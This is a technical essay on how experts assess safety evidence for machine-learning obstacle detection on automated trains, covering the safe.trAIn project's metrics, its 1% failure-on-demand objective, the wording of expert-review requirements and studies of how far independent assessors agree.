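The project had a prototype of such a monitor, called PROWL, which stores typical visual features for each known kind of object and flags anything that does not match. In the keynote talk *safe.trAIn*, Zeller (2025) showed it flagging a shopping cart and a signal box that were not on the list of known objects. PROWL also flags known objects, including people, when their important features are hidden, and it has difficulty separating unknown objects from the background.

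The uncertainty concern covers noise in the data, gaps in what the model has learned and inputs from outside its intended domain. Zeller and Schnitzer write that the project did not address this concern. But Zeller's talk describes the handling of uncertainty as partially implemented, and Meller and colleagues describe a component that combines uncertainties from several detectors. These accounts may be compatible, since software can pass on uncertainty estimates that nobody has shown to be reliable.

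Handling data drift requires a monitor that detects in real time when inputs change or performance falls. Methods for detecting both exist, but the project had not yet applied them to the train.

The reason for a gap matters to experts deciding whether to accept it. If a team has not yet applied an available method, the experts can send the work back. If no method exists, more work by the same team may not help, but the experts can restrict the system's use or ask for other safeguards.

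Zeller's talk describes a safety case with five parts that can compensate for one another's weaknesses: suitable processes, redundancy, an understanding of why the system behaves as it does, testing, and monitoring during operation. The list of concerns belongs to the part on processes. In principle, stricter monitoring could make up for the open concerns, but three of the four are open partly because the project had not shown that it had a reliable monitor.

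### Metrics that experts have to interpret

The partners identified and implemented 20 metrics and wrote a fact sheet on the functions and limits of each. Several produce a picture or a score whose meaning is not obvious.

QI², which Siemens Mobility developed with Düsseldorf University of Applied Sciences, checks the quality of a dataset by examining how inputs relate to outputs among neighbouring data points. Where the relation is simple, the output changes steadily with the input. A sudden jump in the output after a small change in the input can indicate a boundary between two classes or a mistake in the data. QI² displays these local relations in three-dimensional histograms, which Zeller and Schnitzer note that human experts must analyse. Meller and colleagues report that, in a demonstration on handwritten digits, the tool identified uniform clusters and images that did not fit the expected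 distribution.

ECS, a related tool from the same developers, compares data points in pairs. It sorts each pair by whether the inputs are close or far apart and whether the outputs are close or far apart. Two similar images with very different labels may indicate an outlier. Someone first has to choose how to measure distance and which distances count as small.

Someone has to look at each outlier before the developers decide what to do with it. Suppose a tool picks out an image labelled "person" that resembles images of empty track. The label may be wrong, in which case deleting the image improves the dataset. But the image may also show someone lying between the rails, and deleting it would then remove a rare example that the detector badly needs.

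The explainability metrics require even more interpretation. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output. The project kept the parts above a cut-off and calculated their intersection over union with the true track, to see how much of the influence came from the track. A low score might mean that the network relies on irrelevant scenery or on something helpful beside the track, such as a row of masts.

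Another method, TCAV, uses example images to define a concept, then scores how relevant that concept is to one of the network's output classes. Zeller's talk describes a test of the class "obstacle" in which the concepts "vehicle" and "human on rail" received identical scores. Zeller concluded that the class was responding to a context common to both. If that context is the surrounding track, the network may have learned little about what a person looks like. One drawback Zeller lists is that the method lacks clear guidelines for interpreting scores and setting thresholds.

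Thresholds are hard to set for the other metrics too, because it may be unclear how much a single concern affects the safety of the whole system. Suppose better inspection reduces the share of wrong labels from 2% to 1%. If nobody can say how many collisions this prevents, experts cannot use a tolerable number of collisions to calculate a tolerable share of wrong labels. Zeller and Schnitzer say the project defined thresholds only where possible, to help experts judge whether a requirement is met.

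### The 1% objective

At the level of the whole system, the project did set a number. Its analyses showed that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year, so a failure rate per hour would have been a poor measure. The partners chose the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the probability that the system fails when an obstacle is actually there, and set the objective at 1%. They calculated it as

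PFD = 1 − recall, where recall = TP / (TP + FN).

TP is the number of obstacles detected and FN is the number missed. If a system detects 495 of 500 obstacles, its recall is 0.99 and its PFD is 1%.

Meller and colleagues report that safety experts derived the objective from event trees, which are diagrams of an event's possible consequences with a probability on each branch. The result corresponds to the second of the four safety integrity levels that railway engineers use to grade safety functions. Meller and colleagues add that an earlier study, ATO-Risk, had reached the same level, but Röhrig considers that study's risk analysis not fully applicable to safe.trAIn.

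The practical effect of a 1% PFD depends on how often trains meet obstacles. If each of 500 trains met one dangerous obstacle a year, the fleet would miss about five a year. A 1% objective is much easier to test than a very small failure rate. If test encounters were independent and represented real operation, about 300 without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the PFD is below 1%, compared with the three million trials calculated earlier for a rate of one in a million.

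Someone must also define what counts as a detection. A train's camera takes many images as the train approaches a person. Suppose the detector misses the person in nine images and finds them in the tenth, when it is too late to brake. Recall is 10% if testers count each image and 100% if they count the whole encounter once, although the safety function has failed. Zeller's talk specifies that testers should evaluate hits and misses against the definition of the safety functions, so the result depends on how well experts have written that definition.

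Recall also does not measure false alarms. A system that reports an obstacle in every image has perfect recall but would prevent the train from ever departing. The project therefore also evaluated precision, the share of reported obstacles that are real.

### The human driver as a yardstick

Meller and colleagues cite a 1993 work by Hinzen that puts a train driver's probability of error at 1%, the same figure as the objective. It is not entirely clear how far the objective is based on this comparison. Meller and colleagues describe both the event trees and the comparison. Zeller's talk presents the target as a comparison with the driver, "overall as good as driver", while Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, class it as an explicit estimate of risk. A safety case should make clear which argument supports the objective,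 because if Hinzen's figure is wrong, an argument from the driver fails, while a separate risk analysis could still stand.

Comparing the system with a driver is attractive because the alternatives are weak. Thomas and Conrad point out that no industry has a universal set of rules for safety-critical machine learning, and that existing driverless metros run in protected surroundings. But they also find that driver performance is hard to quantify. Simple approaches assume an error probability of one in a thousand per hour, which would lead to comparatively strict objectives for a detection system. However, a 2024 analysis of railway accidents by Lahneche and colleagues, which they cite, found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, because they have little chance to see an obstacle and react in time. Thomas and Conrad conclude that using drivers as a reference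 needs to be reconsidered. If the data prove reliable and the authorities and the public accept them, the objectives could become much less strict.

The figures in this dispute measure different things. Hinzen's 1% is a probability of error, while the 30% is a share of accidents avoided, which also depends on how far away the obstacle becomes visible and how quickly the train can stop. A driver may notice a fallen tree at once and still hit it, and an automated train with the same brakes could detect 99 of 100 obstacles and still collide with many of them. The phrase "as good as driver" does not specify whether to compare detections or collisions, and the required performance could differ greatly between the two.

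Better data could settle part of this. An earlier project, ATO-Sense, used simulators to measure how reliably and quickly people detect obstacles, and how attention and fatigue affect them. Drivers' common sense would be harder to measure. Under German operating rules, drivers use it to decide which irregularities could endanger the train, whereas the developers had to specify object sizes, distances, brightness and reflectivity. A comparison limited to those specifications would leave out any danger that a driver would recognise but the developers did not think to list.

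### What the assessors found

The assessors started late because the final safety case was ready only near the end of the project. Röhrig reports that the partners did not fully prove that their safety measures were effective and that parts of the argument were unconvincing, possibly because resources and data were limited. He questions the choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds, the heavy dependence of saliency maps on subjective interpretation, and whether the tests were representative and statistically significant. The partners had not examined whether the software tools used in development were reliable, and it was unclear whether combining the detectors improved overall performance. The first tests showed that the system did not yet detect obstacles well enough for its intended use, though Röhrig gives no figure.

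Meller and colleagues give a milder account. They write that the assessment found the validation approaches and the basic procedure plausible and comprehensible, with reservations because the system was a prototype. Röhrig also calls the method promising if applied more fully and precisely. The main difference is that he says more about the weakness of the evidence. TÜV Rheinland was a partner and had little reason to exaggerate the project's faults, so its criticism deserves considerable weight.

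The project also added a section, which the partners called "section 2½", to the technical safety report to cover the uncertainties typical of AI. It deals particularly with dangerous failures that testers have found and developers cannot remove. Such failures can persist because changing a network to correct one error may have unwanted effects elsewhere. An assessor then has to decide whether the system is acceptable with a known fault. Röhrig shares TÜV NORD's view that such assessments rely more on individual judgement, and adds that the result depends heavily on the assessor's expertise.

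## Writing a requirement that experts will judge

When no metric can show that a concern has been addressed, a team needs a requirement that people can judge. Schnitzer and colleagues give an example for the concern of poor model design choices. It requires that the developers have justified their choices and that "the rationale has been reviewed and approved by at least n independent experts". This is a qualitative verifiable requirement, which a team shows it has met through documents, process checks or expert approval instead of a metric and a threshold.

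An auditor can count the approvals but cannot tell from them whether the design is sound. Suppose the developers of the track detector shrink each camera image to 512 pixels wide to save computing time. If the camera has a 30-degree field of view, a track 500 metres ahead is then only about three pixels wide, and the network may fail to detect it. If the train needs 500 metres to stop, the system may not recognise in time that an obstacle is on the train's track. Three experts could still approve the design, which would meet the requirement.

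*Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind AI regulation, calls a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence does not justify the claim. The claim that three experts approved the design is not fragile, since anyone can look up the approvals. But if those approvals are the only support for claiming that the design is sound, that claim is fragile on both counts, because three other experts might have refused to approve it and a signature gives no reason to believe that the detector's range is long enough.

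### Where judgement enters the wording

The word "justified" leaves the developers to decide what a justification must show. They could write that small images save computing time and are common in published networks, which may be true but has no bearing on the stopping distance. The wording also leaves open which choices need a justification. Schnitzer and colleagues mention the type of model and its hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training. Their *AI Hazard Management* also includes the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, and the metrics for evaluating performance. A developer's own list could easily omit image size.

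The wording does not specify what the experts must know or who selects them. A machine learning specialist might not know the stopping distance, and a railway engineer might overlook a line about image size. A developer who selects the reviewers can also favour people likely to agree.

"Independent" here means that reviewers should be independent of both the developer and one another. An expert from another department may still depend on the developer's budget and deadline. Independence among reviewers is harder to arrange. Three reviewers who have never met might all have trained in the car industry, where vehicles stop in a much shorter distance, and might all accept the small images for that reason.

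The reviewers' verdict also depends on the evidence they see. In the example, they review the rationale, which the developer writes. If the rationale reports only the average intersection over union, they may miss the fault, because distant track makes up few of an image's pixels. Reviewers who see the scores broken down by distance are much more likely to notice it.

Finally, the requirement has no rule for dissent. If the developer asks five experts and three approve, the design has "at least" three approvals, and the safety case need not mention the two who refused.

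### The track detector's requirements

Schnitzer and colleagues wrote requirements for three of the track detector's safety concerns: inaccurate labels, synthetic data and lack of robustness. Some of the requirements are numerical, but all of them contain decisions by experts.

| Requirement | Evidence | What experts decide |
|---|---|---|
| The labelling process follows established quality guidelines | Process documents | Which guidelines apply and what counts as a correct label |
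| The labelling staff take a test on the guidelines | Test records | The questions and the pass mark |
| Human inspectors review more than x% of the labels | Inspection report | The value of x |
| Wrong labels change the model's score by at most ε | Scores of two models, one trained on accurate labels and one on inaccurate labels | Which errors to introduce, and ε |
| Scores on real and synthetic images differ by at most ε | Scores on both sets | Which images to compare, and ε |
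| Adversarial robustness is unnecessary | Written argument and a mixed team's approval | Whether the argument holds |
| The score in each listed condition is at least v | Test scores | The conditions, and v for each |

A process requirement should cover what the process specifies as well as whether staff follow it, as the labelling guidelines show. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that one person might label only the metal rails as track while another labels the whole track structure, so two careful people could produce incompatible labels. A guideline that defines track removes the ambiguity, but an auditor who checks only that staff followed it will not discover whether the definition is right for a train.

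As worded, the requirement on staff is met if they are tested on their knowledge of the guidelines, even if they all fail. Schnitzer and colleagues evidently intended that staff must pass, since they mention passing a test in the accompanying explanation. The requirement itself should include the pass mark, because an auditor may have nothing else to go by.

The requirement on adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs that an attacker has designed to fool the network) is the closest to the example for design choices. It names the team's fields of expertise but does not set a minimum number of people or require independence. The example for design choices includes both conditions but names no field of expertise.

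The argument about adversarial robustness has two grounds. An attack is unlikely, and researchers disagree about whether hardening a model against such attacks is worthwhile. A reviewer should judge these separately, because the first is a reason to think that the danger is small, while the second is only a reason to doubt one remedy. If an attack became likely, for example because attackers gained an easy way to alter the camera images, doubts about hardening would not make the train safe. A single signature under the whole argument doesn't show which ground persuaded the reviewer.

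### Thresholds as expert judgements

The values of ε and v in a numerical requirement are expert judgements, made by the same kind of mixed team as an approval, so the requirement is less objective than it looks. *AI Hazard Management* suggests a team that includes business representatives, who may know what false alarms cost a railway but also have an interest in a threshold that the product can reach. The published requirements call for the team to define thresholds in advance. This is an important protection, because a team that already knows the detector scores 0.78 in fog can easily find reasons for a threshold of 0.75.

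The two thresholds also affect each other. Suppose v for fog is 0.80, and the team tests the detector on simulated fog because it has few real images. If ε, the permitted gap between scores on real and synthetic images, is 0.05, a detector that scores 0.82 on the simulated images can meet both requirements and still score only 0.77 in real fog. To allow for the gap, the team would have to require v + ε, or 0.85, on the simulated images. Even this assumes that a gap measured on other images is no larger in fog. The comparison can also mislead if the real and synthetic sets contain different shares of bad weather, so Schnitzer and colleagues require the two sets to match in such respects.

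System-level safety can inform a threshold if engineers can calculate how errors in the component lead to failures of the whole. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. In the time available, a neural network examines 12 camera images, and the software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. The system therefore fails when the network misses the sign in 7 or more images. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and the images are independent,

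P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12. The limit of 0.0002 corresponds to a p of about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the formula gives a failure probability of about 0.00005. The network may thus miss the sign in one image out of ten, although the whole system may fail in only one operation out of 5,000.

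This derivation replaces an arbitrary threshold with one that people can check, but it starts from judgements. The limit depends on experts' decision to class a missing alert as a minor failure, partly because the pilot is also looking for the sign. The derivation also assumes that an aircraft meets an average of two signs per flight. An earlier analysis of the same system, by Dmitriev and colleagues, produced a threshold that differs by a factor of almost two. It permitted a miss probability of 0.19 and required 5 detections instead of 6. It used a different probability distribution, which Pai considers weakly justified. By Pai's formula, its values give a failure probability of about 0.0004, twice the limit.

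Independence is the weakest assumption, because successive images of the same scene look alike. Suppose low sun hides the sign in all 12 images in one out of every thousand taxi operations. The average miss probability per image hardly changes, but the system now fails in at least 0.1% of operations, five times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and uses the assumption only to derive the requirements. Testers must then verify the requirements, including the one for the whole taxi operation, on realistic sequences.

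The train team could similarly derive the threshold v from its objective that the system miss at most 1% of obstacles. Engineers could worsen the track detector's output in a simulation and record how often the whole system then misses an obstacle. The threshold would be the score at which these misses reach the share of the 1% that the team has allotted to track detection. Experts would still have to choose that share and decide whether to trust the simulation. Before anyone runs a test, a regulator can separately decide how much overall risk is acceptable.

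Schnitzer and colleagues warn that fixed thresholds on every metric could create false confidence, so they also want the mixed team to discuss the results and record why the evidence is adequate.

### How many reviewers

Schnitzer and colleagues say that n, the number of reviewers, should depend on how critical the application is and how much the design choices could affect safety, but they give no formula.

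Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves a bad design 20% of the time. If three reviewers decide independently, all three approve it with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%. Now suppose there is a 30% probability that the reviewers share one blind spot and decide as one. In that case three reviewers are no better than one, and the probability that all approve is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2³ = 0.0656, or about 6.6%.

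| Reviewers | Fully independent | 30% chance of a shared blind spot | 10% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 6.0% | 2.0% |

With a 30% chance of a shared blind spot, the result never falls below 6%, however many reviewers the team adds. With a 10% chance, two reviewers are enough to bring it below 6%. A team that has the budget for another reviewer should therefore prioritize finding someone with a different background over increasing the number of reviewers.

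Dissent matters because a developer who can ignore refusals can satisfy the requirement more easily by asking more reviewers. The figure of 0.8% assumes that the developer asks exactly three people and needs all three to approve. If the developer asks five independent reviewers and reports any three approvals, a bad design passes 5.8% of the time. With ten reviewers, it passes 32% of the time.

Each of these percentages is the chance that a bad design is approved. The chance that an approved design is bad also depends on how often developers submit bad ones.

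The assumed error rate of 20% may be optimistic. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with 607 reviewers for a medical journal. In the first test paper, the reviewers found on average 2.58 of nine major errors. Short training raised the number only slightly. A reviewer can still reject a paper for one error after missing the other eight, but the result gives little reason to assume that a qualified reader will find a particular flaw.

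Research on double inspection supports having reviewers work separately. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, notes that if one inspector detects 70% of targets, two independent inspectors would detect 91% and three 97.3%, but that people who check the same work are rarely independent. In two laboratory experiments, participants searched images for rare targets, much as radiologists read mammograms. Second inspectors searched for significantly less time than first inspectors when they could see the first inspectors' marks, but showed no sign of reduced effort when they could not. Teams of two still found more targets than individuals in both experiments, so a second reviewer can be useful even without separate votes.

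Reviewing a design differs from searching an image. Cymek cites research suggesting that people reduce their effort less on difficult tasks, where they feel their contribution matters. Expert reviewers may therefore be more diligent than the second inspectors were. But a design review has no marked targets to reveal a lapse.

### A tighter requirement

The published example can be made more exact in five stages, here for the track detector. The figures in the new wording are illustrative. The first stage names the choices and the criteria:

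> The developer shall justify in writing the choice of network, image size, loss function and training settings. The justification shall show that the detector (a) finds the track at every distance up to the stopping distance, (b) works in every listed condition and (c) delivers its result in time for the train to brake. It shall also list the alternatives the developer rejected and the reasons for rejecting them.

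A claim that small images are common practice is no longer enough. But someone must work out the right criteria before the review, and reviewers may then look only for the listed problems. A network that confuses two parallel tracks might satisfy all three criteria as written. The requirement therefore needs a fourth criterion, (d), that the reviewers know of no other way the choices could endanger the train.

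The second stage specifies the evidence:

> The reviewers shall receive test scores for each distance and condition, the scores of at least two alternative designs on the same images, and a list of all known failures. They may ask for further tests.

This makes the fault in the small images much easier to see. Training two alternatives takes computing time and staff, and further tests can delay the project. If the reviewers come from outside, the company also has to show them information it would prefer to keep from competitors.

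The third stage describes the reviewers:

> Four people shall review the justification: two specialists in image segmentation, a railway safety engineer and a person with experience of train operation. Each shall have worked in their field for at least five years. None shall have worked on the detector, report to its managers or gain from its approval. The two specialists shall come from different organisations. The independent assessor shall confirm the reviewers before the review, and the developer shall not add or replace reviewers afterwards.

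The team needs two segmentation specialists because the votes of the other three people provide no protection against a flaw that only a segmentation specialist can recognise. On the earlier assumption, such a flaw passes 20% of the time with one specialist and 4% of the time with two independent specialists. Catching flaws that only the railway engineer would recognise still depends on one person. A second engineer would reduce this weakness but cost more.

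Qualified people may be scarce, and strict rules on independence can exclude those who know most about the system. Five years of experience is easy to verify but is an imperfect sign of competence. Someone with three years on railway cameras might be a better reviewer than someone with ten years on medical images.

The fourth stage separates the votes:

> Each reviewer shall vote "met", "not met" or "outside my competence" on every criterion and give written reasons before seeing any other reviewer's vote. At least two reviewers shall vote "met" or "not met" on each criterion.

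Separate votes stop a junior reviewer from following a senior one. They also prevent useful exchanges, such as the railway engineer telling the segmentation specialists how far the train travels while braking. Reviewers could put factual questions to the developer before voting, with the answers shared among all four, and discuss the case after they vote. Formal procedures for combining expert judgements cover this step in more detail. Written reasons take longer than signatures, but they let an assessor see whether a reviewer considered the stopping distance.

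The fifth stage settles what happens to dissent:

> One vote of "not met" shall block approval. The developer shall then change the design or answer the objection in writing, and the same reviewers shall vote once more. If any objection remains, the requirement is not met. The safety case shall include every vote and reason from both rounds.

This rule blocks more good designs than a majority rule would. If each of four independent reviewers wrongly objects to a good design 10% of the time, at least one objects in 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, of cases. But a majority rule would let three people outvote the railway engineer on a danger that only the engineer understands. For a safety function, the extra round of voting is probably better than that risk.

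If each reviewer needs three days, one such review takes 12 working days, and ten procedural concerns would take 120. A team would have to reserve the full procedure for the decisions that matter most to safety and use fewer reviewers elsewhere. Even with all five additions, an auditor still verifies the votes, not whether the judgement behind them is sound. But the assessor can now examine the criteria, test results and reasons, and disagree with them.

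### When signing replaces checking

Detailed requirements can also lead people to complete a review form without thinking about the design. Hospitals have long had this problem, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double check, but rarely did it independently. Usually the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and errors were no less frequent with these checks than with a single check. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

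*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's units, describes how nurses responded to a rule requiring two signatures. They were short of time and colleagues, so they adopted a form of checking that produced the signatures. An auditor who counted signatures would have found excellent compliance, but the researchers judged the checking "performative at best". One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

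Boredom should be less of a problem for experts than for nurses, because an expert may review a network design a few times a year, while a nurse repeats the same check many times a day. But reviewing could also become routine if a developer retrains the detector every month and asks the same reviewers to approve each version. They may then compare the new document with the old one instead of examining the design. The remedy in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, is for the second nurse to work directly from the original order and see the first nurse's check only afterwards. For the train, each reviewer would start from the test results and operating conditions, not from a colleague's completed form.

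More reminders are unlikely to help much. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found that emails reminding peer reviewers to check the items on reporting checklists probably had little or no effect on how complete the published reports were. It may be better to add a question that reviewers cannot answer with a tick, such as "What is the most likely way in which this design would cause the train to miss an obstacle?" If several reviewers gave identical or empty answers, the assessor would have reason to suspect that they had not examined the design closely.

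The assessor could also test the review by planting a fault in a practice document. Airports similarly insert fake threat images into baggage scans to keep screeners alert. If two of four reviewers missed a planted error in the stopping distance, the assessor would have direct evidence that the review was weak. Planted faults take time to prepare, and they must never reach the real design documents. They also test only for mistakes somebody has already thought of.

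## Checking whether experts agree

Even when a requirement is carefully worded, the verdict can depend on who reviews the evidence. Before relying on the requirement, a team can check for this by having several assessors rate the same evidence independently, then measuring their inter-rater agreement, which is how closely their ratings match.

For the track detector, the team might collect 50 items, each a design choice with its justification and test results. Some could come from earlier projects, and some could contain deliberate faults. Every assessor gets the same documents and criteria, and nobody sees another assessor's verdict until all are in. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) likewise recommends that members of a review team first review the case independently, to avoid groupthink. It also suggests that a new team practise on a smaller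 safety case and compare its results with the original reviewers'.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two assessors rate the 50 items as follows:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 35 | 6 |
| A fails | 6 | 3 |

The two experts agree on 38 of the 50 items, or 76%. But each of them passes 41 items, or 82%, so they would often agree even if they ignored the evidence. If each passed items at random at that rate, both would pass an item with probability 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.672, and both would fail it with probability 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.032. They would therefore agree by chance on about 70% of the items.

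Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.760 − 0.705) / (1 − 0.705) ≈ 0.19,

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 if the assessors always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance would predict. Textbooks attach labels such as "moderate" to ranges of values, but these are conventions, and a team still has to decide how much agreement its requirement needs.

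Fifty items also leave a wide margin of error. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for this kappa runs from about −0.2 to 0.6. With 200 similar items, the interval would be half as wide.

### When nearly everything passes

Kappa can be misleading when almost all the designs should pass. Suppose two assessors work independently and each gives the right verdict on 90% of good designs and 90% of bad ones. They then agree on 82% of designs, whatever the mix of good and bad. If half the designs are bad, kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are bad, chance agreement rises to about 76% and kappa falls to 0.25, although the assessors are as accurate as before. If both assessors pass everything, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and kappa is undefined.

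A low kappa in such a case may mean only that the trial contained too few bad designs to show whether the assessors can recognise one. Including more bad designs would fix this. The team should then report the proportion of bad designs, because kappa will probably be lower in ordinary use than in the trial.

Counting agreement on failures separately also helps. In the table above, assessor A fails nine items and B fails only three of those nine. This should worry a certifier more than the 76%, because the main purpose of the review is to stop bad designs.

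### Other measures of agreement

Cohen's kappa compares two assessors who both rate every item. The requirement drafted earlier for the track detector has four reviewers and lets them vote "outside my competence", which leaves gaps in the data. Krippendorff's alpha is a better choice there. It is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were distributed among the items at random. Alpha works with any number of assessors and with missing ratings. It can also count a difference between grades 1 and 4 as worse than one between grades 1 and 2. A weighted version of kappa does the same for two assessors who use ordered grades.

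For numerical scores, the usual measure is an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. A team has to choose between a version that measures consistency and one that measures absolute agreement. Suppose one assessor gives five designs scores of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, and another scores each design 1.5 points higher. The consistency version is 1, because the two sets of scores have the same order and spacing, but the absolute version is 0.69. If the pass mark is 6, the generous assessor passes four designs and the strict one passes three, so a requirement with a pass mark needs the absolute version. Like kappa, an intraclass correlation falls when the items are very similar.

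### Separate teams, the same process

Some of the clearest evidence on assessor reliability comes from hospitals' use of failure mode and effects analysis. A team maps a process, lists how each step could fail, and scores each failure for severity, probability and detectability. The team then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, which determines what it tackles first.

In *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) had two multidisciplinary groups from the same English hospital trust analyse the same process, the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each group listed about 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Westgard (2012) summarises the other results in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*. The groups' risk priority numbers totalled 1,165 and 4,518, and they did not agree on the five most serious failures.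 They made 26 and 39 recommendations, nine of which were the same.

Kappa cannot be calculated for such lists, because nobody can count the failures that both groups missed. The simplest formula ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping gives a rough estimate here. If the groups had searched independently and all failures were equally easy to find, the total would be about 50 × 50 / 17, or 147. The groups found 83 different failures between them, which leaves 64 that neither found. The true number is probably higher, since both groups will tend to find the obvious failures.

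Part of the gap between the totals could come from multiplying the scores. If one group scores a failure 5 on all three scales and the other scores it 6, the risk priority numbers are 125 and 216, so a one-point disagreement on each scale makes the second number more than 70% higher.

This was a single comparison in one hospital trust. Its result is most relevant to the first step in managing AI safety concerns, when a team decides which concerns apply to its system. If every team starts from the same published list, their choices should overlap more. The list helps less with concerns specific to a particular use, which each team has to think of for itself.

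### Rating integrity levels

A study of the car industry comes closer to certification. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily people can avoid the harm). They then use a table to convert these ratings into an integrity level. The levels run from QM, which adds no requirements under the standard, through A, B and C to D, the strictest. The level determines how rigorously the company has to develop and test the system.

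Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, asked 12 practitioners with functional safety experience to rate two events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. In one, the pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist, and in the other it brakes unintentionally. The participants worked in three groups of four for four 25-minute rounds, and some changed groups after the first and third rounds.

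In the first round, the three groups gave three different levels for each event. In the second round, two groups rated the collision C and the third group rated it QM, three steps lower. The researchers then handed out rules for rating severity and controllability, based on factors such as speed and distance. In the next round, the groups again gave three different levels for each event. They didn't agree on any event until the last round, when they all rated the unintended braking A but still gave different levels for the collision.

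Even that agreement was partly superficial. Two groups expected light or moderate injuries from the braking and the third expected severe ones, but their other ratings also differed, so all three arrived at level A. At the highest exposure, for example, the table assigns A both to light injuries that at least 90% of people could avoid and to severe injuries that at least 99% could avoid. A team that compares only final levels would miss the disagreement, which could matter when engineers choose safety measures.

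The researchers wrote no rule for exposure because they thought the answer was almost certain, but the groups' exposure ratings for the collision varied more than their other ratings. People who draft a requirement may be poor judges of which words need explaining, and they can use a trial to find out.

With two events and three groups, the study is too small for a useful agreement statistic. The rounds were also not fully independent, because each group kept the same moderator throughout. Assessors in a real project have more than 25 minutes and can ask for information, but they also face a pressure that was absent from the workshop, to assign a lower level because it makes development cheaper.

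### Two committees for the same papers

The largest experiment tested whether reviewers of scientific papers agree. In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, chose about 10% of its submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees that did not know of the duplication. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) analysed the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have led to disagreement on 35.1%. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

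Kappa, calculated from their table, is just under 0.35. This includes, as agreements, 118 papers whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without these papers, kappa is 0.31. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes an earlier version of the experiment, which used 170 papers from the 2014 conference and produced a similar rate of disagreement.

Some of the details matter more for certification than the headline figure:

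- For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. Unanimity within one panel is therefore weak evidence that another panel would agree.
- One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If the flags cover all 882 papers, the committees agreed on about 96% of them, with a kappa of only about 0.11.
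- If the conference had accepted only the papers recommended for talks or special mention, the committees would have chosen 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three.

The conference asked the senior reviewers of the disputed papers what had happened. In 48% of answers, they called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right. Some disputes arose because one committee found a serious fault, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed.

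The experiment's results apply only partly to certification. A conference selects the best papers from a large pile, partly on novelty and interest, while a certifier compares one system with a fixed standard. Assessors should agree more often if the standard is clear. They also have more time than unpaid reviewers with several papers to read. But a railway that needs machine learning specialists may have to recruit them from much the same community as the reviewers. The ethics flags resemble a safety review more closely than the acceptance decisions do, because reviewers had to recognise a rare problem under uncertain criteria. Agreement on those flags was very poor.

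### Assessors of AI evidence

There appears to be no published experiment in which independent assessors judge the same safety case for an AI system, or the same evidence for a qualitative safety requirement. There is some related work on security, which deals with deliberate attacks. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) presents a method in which an assessor inspects specified project files and scores each security control from 0 to 3 according to written criteria. Software then uses the scores to calculate how feasible various attacks are.

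Huang and colleagues designed the method because many existing ones rely on checklists, narrative justifications or an assessor's own scoring, so assessors may interpret the same evidence differently. That criticism also applies to qualitative requirements, many of which depend on a written justification. The researchers proved that their software never rates an attack as more feasible when the controls get stronger, but the proof covers only the calculation. A person still assigns each score, and if two assessors score a control differently, the software's results can differ too.

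Three experts independently reviewed the 155 test cases in *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of tests for the safety of AI agents, and chose an action for each. All three chose the same action for 93 cases (60.0%), and at least two agreed on every case. The experts were judging the quality of tests, which is a narrower task than deciding whether a product is safe.

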